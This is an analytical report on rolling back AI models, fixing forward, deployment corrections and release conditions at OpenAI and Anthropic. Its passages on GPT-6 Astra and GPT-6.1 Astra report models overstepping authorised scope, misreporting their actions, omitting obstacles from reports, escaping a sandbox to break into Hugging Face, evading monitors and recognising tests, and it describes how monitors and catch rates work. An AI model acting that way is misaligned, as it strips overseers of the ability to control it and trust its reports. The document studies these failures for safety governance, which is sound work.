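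Transaction limits cap the loss when compensation fails. Suppose an agent may issue 20 refunds an hour of up to $50 each, and the team takes three hours to notice that it is paying the wrong people. The loss by then is at most $3,000, but it can reach $27,000 if the agent keeps working through a 24-hour rollback. The team should therefore switch off the refund tool immediately, then restore the old version. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, recommends a similar order: pause the agent's ability to act, require human approval, revoke its temporary credentials and keep the session records for investigators.

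Requiring approval for everything that is hard to reverse can produce too many requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded tasks, and their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. That is manageable for someone who gives an agent five tasks a day, but at a hundred tasks a day people would probably start approving requests without reading them.

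### The costs of going back

People adapt to a version, so they may resist losing it whether the replacement is newer or older. A well-documented case is the withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025, when OpenAI moved users to GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the company retired several older models from its consumer apps at the same time. So those users had no older model to return to on the day GPT-5's autoswitcher broke.

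Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some complaints about broken work routines and others that sounded like grief. Altman called the sudden withdrawal of GPT-4o a mistake, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model's warmth. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users chose it each day, though on a service of that size this could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

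Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Users' rights came up more often in posts complaining about the loss of model choice, which suggests that this loss helped turn private disappointment into a campaign. The posts were all in English and came from 381 accounts on one platform, so we can't infer from them how most users felt. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found attachment in 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English posts from the first 48 hours. It recommends gradual rollouts, announced retirement dates and a period in which both models are available.

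A team can't give users months of notice before an urgent rollback. OpenAI was right to remove the April update quickly, even though its test users liked it. A canary reduces the disruption because few people have had time to get used to the candidate, especially if the team tells them that the version is temporary. An old version can also be popular without being safe. OpenAI had described GPT-5 as less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so bringing back GPT-4o returned some users to a model with more of the fault that had led to the April rollback.

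A rollback can also undo security fixes. The new protections in Anthropic's browser pilot roughly halved the success rate of prompt injection, and a rollback that removed them would have lost that gain. Teams should ship security fixes separately where possible, or add them to the old version before restoring it. A patched old version needs testing, because it differs from the one that served users before.

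The old version may also no longer be available. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1 was removed from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its launch, though developers could still use it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI announces retirements in advance by email and on a web page. A company that relies on someone else's model should check that its fallback will still be available when the conditional release ends.

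### When to fix forward

Fixing forward means correcting the new version instead of restoring the old one. It makes sense when the old version has a more serious fault, when the provider has retired it, or when the update has irreversibly changed stored data. It can also make sense when the cause of the problem is clear and the repair is small. Anthropic reversed its change to Claude Code's reasoning effort and withdrew the brevity instruction, but repaired the caching bug.

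A slow rollback strengthens the case for trying a fix first. Suppose a rollback takes 24 hours, and engineers can produce a fix with a 70% chance of working in 6 hours. If they try the fix first and roll back only if it fails, users face the problem for an average of 6 + 0.3 × 24 hours, or about 13 hours, instead of 24. If the rollback takes ten minutes, the team should roll back first and work on the fix afterwards.

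The great advantage of rolling back over writing a fix is that the team needs to know only which release caused the damage, not why. If the team tries a fix first, it should set a deadline after which it rolls back if the fix isn't ready, because engineers tend to be optimistic about their own fixes. It can prepare the rollback while it works on the fix. A fix is a new candidate, so even in an emergency it should pass the hard gates before it reaches everyone.

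### Deployment corrections

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early account of how developers of the most capable models could respond to dangers discovered after release. It focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people design pathogens. A company can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, prohibit certain uses or shut the model down. It can also combine these measures, for example by moving everyone except emergency services to an older model.

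The process that O'Brien and colleagues describe has four stages. The company first prepares by identifying threats, setting thresholds for action, deciding who has authority and arranging fallbacks with customers. It then monitors the model, carries out a correction when necessary, and restores service after testing and a review of the cause. O'Brien and colleagues also want contracts to allow for sudden restrictions, so that a company doesn't bring back a dangerous model to keep a promise of uninterrupted service.

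Their most important warning about rollbacks is that the previous version may have the same fault. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model secretly takes over computing power from other copies of itself. The company shuts it down and doesn't bring back earlier models until it has checked them for the same behaviour. The old version's record is good evidence that it is safe to restore after an ordinary regression, but much weaker evidence about a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test.

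O'Brien and colleagues also expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models as customers came to depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before much else relied on either. The protest over GPT-4o suggests that this concern was justified, and that emotional dependence matters as well as technical dependence.

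Later work has extended the idea more than tested it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) made deployment corrections one layer in a wider set of defences. *Beyond Training* found that four providers had partly documented how they limit, suspend or retire access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company's policy for mentioning rollback and, as a last resort, removal from the market without stating precisely what would trigger them. Restricting access to a model does nothing about the emails its agents have already sent, a problem that the 2023 framework largely leaves out and the research on compensating actions addresses.

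### Rollback drills

Lonkar wants rollback to be a tested procedure, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for exercises that test companies' plans for decisions such as when to restore an earlier model. A drill can measure how long it takes to stop the harm and how long it takes to restore full service, two times that may differ greatly, as OpenAI's stopgap showed. It can also measure how often the rollback succeeds, whether the restored version matches its old scores, how much of users' later work survives, and how many of the agent's outside actions staff can find and compensate.

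*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested rollback on a simulated robot that received six rounds of upgrades. When an upgraded skill began to behave differently after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases. This is weak evidence about chatbots, but rollback failed about one time in five in a system designed for it, which is a good reason not to assume it will work. The method also checks before each upgrade that rollback and emergency stops will still work afterwards, because an upgrade can break the mechanism for undoing it.

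A few successful rollback drills are weak evidence that rollback is reliable, since even after 20 successes in a row the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. The canary is a good place for at least one drill, because the team can return a small group of users to the current version and check what happens to memory the candidate actually wrote.

At least one drill should take place at night. In O'Brien and colleagues' example of a model that takes over computing power, the security chief and the chief executive are asleep when staff conclude, by five in the morning, that there has been a hack. The leader of the night team orders the shutdown alone, before anyone knows that the model is responsible. A night drill would show whether that person has the necessary passwords and would order a shutdown without phoning somebody first.

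## Conditions attached to the strongest models, 2025 to 2026

The developers of the strongest AI models also have to decide what to do with mixed results. Their mistakes can do far more harm than a document assistant's missing sources, which a team can fix the next week. A model that can break into well-protected computers could do permanent damage in an evening. Between December 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI made four such decisions in public, releasing three models and withholding one. Most of the evidence comes from its system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and known risks.

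### Four decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its fast version, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored below GPT-5.1 Instant on a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). In *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI attributed part of the drop to mistakes by its automatic grader. The rest seemed to be a real regression on some requests for help with illicit activities, which OpenAI said it would investigate for future updates. It also noted that the model still did better than an October version of GPT-5 Instant, but that is not very reassuring because people were using GPT-5.1 by then.

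GPT-5.2 Instant also refused fewer requests for sexual text. In this case OpenAI did add a condition, which was extra safeguards in ChatGPT outside the model. It also checked that its existing protections for known minors still seemed to work.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on abilities that could cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

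Most of Astra's results were better than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also based a test on an incident that summer, when two models it was evaluating escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When given an impossible or very hard task in this test, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

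The main regression was in monitoring. OpenAI reads the reasoning its models write before they act, to look for signs of bad behaviour. Astra's reasoning was less revealing than Sol's, and Astra sometimes avoided detection when staff instructed it to.

OpenAI added a monitor to every use of Astra that involves tools. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops anything that may be unauthorised. Accounts that seem risky get stricter refusals. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first and paying ChatGPT users followed within days. OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

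Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the next update, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope or telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported its actions. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult.

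GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's list of regressions. The new model was less resistant to jailbreaks, more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI adjusted its refusals of high-risk requests and planned to reserve the version with the fewest cybersecurity refusals for a smaller, separately approved group.

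| Model | Better | Worse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Conversations about self-harm and mental health | Resisting jailbreaks | Released, with a promise to investigate |
| GPT-6 Astra | Scope, resisting jailbreaks | Ease of monitoring | Released in stages, with more monitoring and restricted cybersecurity work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Persistence on hard tasks | Scope, honest reporting | Withheld |
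| GPT-6.2 Astra | Professional work, cost | Resisting jailbreaks, reporting obstacles, ease of monitoring | Released, with adjusted refusals and tighter access |

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra was different

OpenAI may require each new model to be at least as good as the last one at staying within its scope, which would fit the three Astra decisions. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better at this than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, and GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Honest reporting can't be an equally strict requirement, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it omitted known obstacles more often.

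A test by the UK's AI Security Institute complicates this explanation. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, by tampering with software that other people depend on. Either OpenAI's requirement covers only its own tests, or the company weighed the institute's result against several more favourable ones.

The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were also harder to contain with safeguards outside the model. If a model is easier to jailbreak, its developer can add filters, refuse more requests from suspicious accounts and restrict the most dangerous uses. But overstepping happens during ordinary work for honest users, so vetting users doesn't help. OpenAI's monitor could stop some of it, but the company says such safeguards "cannot replace good alignment".

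Overstepping and poor reporting are also worse in combination. People who leave an agent working for hours find out what it did mainly from its report. If an agent oversteps in 1% of tasks and leaves this out of its report in 10% of those cases, one task in 1,000 contains a hidden overstep. If both rates double, four in 1,000 do. A model that gets worse only at reporting is less dangerous than one that gets worse at both, which may be why GPT-6.2 Astra passed.

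In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain explains that the company couldn't remove the faults and keep the gains because "there's a trade off" between staying in scope and avoiding laziness when a task "hits friction". The behaviour that makes an agent look for another way round a failed login may also make it look for a way round a refusal. If so, limiting the model's users or tasks would not have separated the wanted behaviour from the unwanted, and the model needed more training.

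Timing probably mattered too. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so users lost little by waiting. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had accessed government websites and that another model in training had bypassed a restriction on internet access, so a release that week would have attracted unusual attention. Four decisions by one company are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

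The published rules don't settle the question. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards met this standard but gave no measurable definition of "sufficiently". Jain's "bar" evidently exists too, but it's unclear whether it is a fixed score, a comparison with the previous model or a judgement made in a meeting. The decision does fit OpenAI's promise, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to treat deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch.

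The public record is also skewed towards models that passed. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has a recent card for GPT-6.1 Terra, which belongs to a cheaper line of models, but none for GPT-6.1 Astra. A company has little commercial reason to write a long report on a product it won't sell. Yet readers would learn more about where the limit lies from a report on a blocked model than from another on a model that passed, because it would show how bad a result has to be to block a release.

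### Getting worse at being monitored

A loss of monitorability differs from most regressions because teams rely on monitoring to notice the others. If the candidate model is better at avoiding detection, adding more of the same monitoring only partly solves the problem. OpenAI's monitor checks actions as well as reasoning, so some evidence remains, but an action can look innocent without the reasoning that explains it.

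OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) argues that the worrying results came largely from tests in which staff told Astra to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

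The flags are weaker evidence than they seem, because fewer flags could mean either that a model behaves better or that the monitor notices less, and Astra's reasoning is less revealing. The tests with fixed traps avoid this problem because an attack on a security system is visible in the model's actions. But Astra also recognises tests unusually often. Apollo Research, which evaluated the model before release, concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to a passage quoted by Transformer. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the limitations section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

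OpenAI calls preserving its ability to read models' reasoning a core goal of its research, and says it takes the trend seriously. A useful promise would also set a level of monitorability below which the company won't release a model. The safety overview gives no such level, so readers can't tell how much more monitorability OpenAI would give up for a better model.

The lack of a limit matters because losses in monitorability may accumulate from one model to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI added the GPT-5.2 result to its card in April 2026, more than four months after launch.

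If a monitor catches 90% of serious misbehaviour and four successive models each lower that figure by 4 points, it ends up catching 74%, and the share that escapes rises from 10% to 26%. Comparing each model with a fixed reference, such as GPT-5 Thinking, would expose the decline, provided OpenAI kept the tests out of training. OpenAI would also have to decide what to do when a model lowers the catch rate by more than the tolerated amount. For example, it could restrict the model to work that doesn't involve tools.

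The system card also reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on hateful content in a test of requests that combine text and images. OpenAI notes that the regression isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show how large the true loss might be. For smaller losses like this one, the company would do better to state the largest loss that its data can't rule out.

Monitoring also requires someone to act on its alerts. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model that was supposed to train offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The monitor on the public version of Astra avoids this delay by stopping suspicious activity automatically.

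OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent, a user may be asked to review an action before the task continues, but for developers who connect through the API, the task stops. Stopping the task is sensible when the suspected harm is a break-in. It also resembles a rollback trigger that works on one task at a time, but OpenAI did not say in its two launch announcements how many stopped tasks, or what kind, would make it withdraw the model.

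### Access by vetting

OpenAI set an early precedent for restricting a model to approved users. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts how the company withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released progressively larger versions until November. The feared harms had not appeared, probably in part because people could already get similar models elsewhere. The engineer Chip Huyen argued at the time that a staged release was of little use when others could easily reproduce the work, although it might set a useful precedent.

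Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations solely for defensive security work. The eleven partners that The Decoder lists include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. These organisations maintain widely used software, so when they repair a flaw, many people outside the programme benefit.

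OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a similar way two months later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose identities the government knew. Google also reserves a cybersecurity model for vetted defenders. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* points out that the best capabilities a company can buy off the shelf are therefore weaker than those the laboratories know their models have.

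A random canary would be a poor way to release such a model. It would include attackers in the same proportion as the whole user base, and one attacker may be enough to cause serious harm. Attackers could also improve their chances by opening more accounts. If a company gives a model to a random 1% of accounts, someone with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting it. A rollback wouldn't remove what attackers had already learned from the model.

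Vetting users provides little evidence about ordinary use, because the approved users are security specialists at large companies. They ask unusual questions, notice mistakes quickly, and often work inside systems with strong controls. If an agent oversteps in a bank's isolated test network, someone will probably catch it before it does any harm, but the same overstep on a dentist's office computer could go unnoticed for months.

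Vetting also removes the attackers, the users whom the company most needs to test its safeguards against. Suppose an ordinary service gets ten million requests a day, 100 of them from attackers, and its misuse filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. Each day the filter will catch 90 attacks, miss ten and flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so less than 1% of its flags will be real attacks. A trial with 5,000 honest specialists can't measure any of these rates. It would include no attackers, so it couldn't measure the share of attacks the filter catches. It would also greatly overestimate the false alarm rate, because specialists' legitimate requests look much more like attacks than most people's do.

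Vetted access can show how useful a model is to defenders and whether it breaks rules during long, difficult tasks. The company has to estimate the effects of wider release from simulated attacks and replays of old conversations, and then from a canary with the dangerous abilities switched off.

Vetting also protects only temporarily. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his November essay that the leading American laboratories were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that keeps a model from the public may therefore give defenders a few months to repair their software before somebody else releases an equally capable one. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei defended Anthropic's record partly by pointing out that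 it had held Mythos back for four months. If the estimate of the lead is right, that is a large part of the time available, but whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how many flaws the partners repaired.

### Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's pause

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use in June 2026. According to the launch announcement, safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. This limited the stronger model by task, as the document assistant's team did when it kept the current version for questions about pay and leave.

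A false alarm does much less harm if the request goes to a weaker model than if it is refused. In the example above, 10,000 people a day would get a slightly worse answer instead of none. The company can therefore flag more requests and miss fewer attacks. But the method works only if the filter recognises a dangerous request, and an attacker can split an attack into steps that each look harmless. The company should also tell people when they get the weaker model. Otherwise they may blame the strong model for the quality of the answer, and the company's own measurements of the strong model will be wrong too.

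iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reports that Anthropic had to withdraw the models within days, after a US export control order unrelated to any of the company's own triggers. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The effect on customers was the same as a rollback, but they had no written limit to consult beforehand and no measure to watch. A business that depends on one of the strongest models should therefore plan for a withdrawal that no test result would predict.

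In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of all new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the pause and also proposed principles for AI laws.

The company also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to research future models, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

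The wait exists because models now do much of the work of building their successors. An unnoticed fault in one model could damage the training or testing of the next, and rolling back the first would no longer be enough. Fourteen days gives people some time to study a model before this can happen, but it seems short. In August 2025 Anthropic took about three weeks to begin investigating the routing fault that had made Claude's answers worse, although staff deliberately examining a new model should notice problems sooner than staff reading complaints.

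Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's proposed laws would make the regulator a single point of failure and would protect large laboratories from competitors, because only large laboratories could afford to follow the rules. These are serious objections to a legal power to block models, but they don't apply to conditions that Anthropic imposes on itself.

Forecasters worry instead that the measures are too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that is roughly right, the delay is best judged mainly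 by how Anthropic uses the six weeks, for example to improve the new model's security, and very little by how much it slows AI.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Anthropic's broader claim that its example will raise standards across the industry. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" and that being at the front encourages others to race. Competitors didn't stop, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and the announcement. A voluntary pause puts the company that adopts it at a disadvantage and leaves its rivals free to continue, so it is a more credible sign of concern but less likely to last.

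### What an outsider could check

The companies have published a good deal about their conditions, but they're more specific about when a model may go out than about when it must come back. An outsider who wanted to know whether they had kept their word would need more information:

| Condition | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards must sufficiently minimise severe harm | The measure and score that count as sufficient |
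| OpenAI's monitor stops possibly unauthorised actions | The number or kind of stops that would withdraw the model |
| OpenAI restricts the most permissive cybersecurity access | The criteria for approving users and for removing them |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research | The date the model was ready, and a log of its use |
| Anthropic delays pretraining until it is satisfied | A list of the work it must finish first |
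| Anthropic pauses general release until it flags misuse better | The filter's current and required rates of missed attacks and false alarms |

The 14-day wait is the easiest condition to check because it has a fixed length and a named exemption. The hardest to check are conditions that end when the company is satisfied. Amodei may well hold Anthropic to a demanding standard in January, but nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether he did or whether the company had lowered the standard in December.

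There are reasonable arguments for keeping some limits private. If OpenAI published exactly what its monitor looks for, attackers would know what to avoid, and future models might learn it from their training data. A public number can also become a target, so that a company works to reach 95% on one test and neglects what the test omits. A company that has promised to withdraw a model at a certain error rate may become reluctant to measure that rate.

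These arguments apply more to the details of a test than to the result that would lead to a withdrawal. OpenAI could promise to withdraw a model if its monitors catch less than a certain share of planted misbehaviour, without revealing what it planted. It could also promise to withdraw a model after a single confirmed break-in at a third party, and neither promise would help an attacker.

If a limit must stay secret, the company could give it to someone outside. Amodei has proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator could confirm that a company followed its own conditions without making them public, but would need to receive the limits before testing begins.
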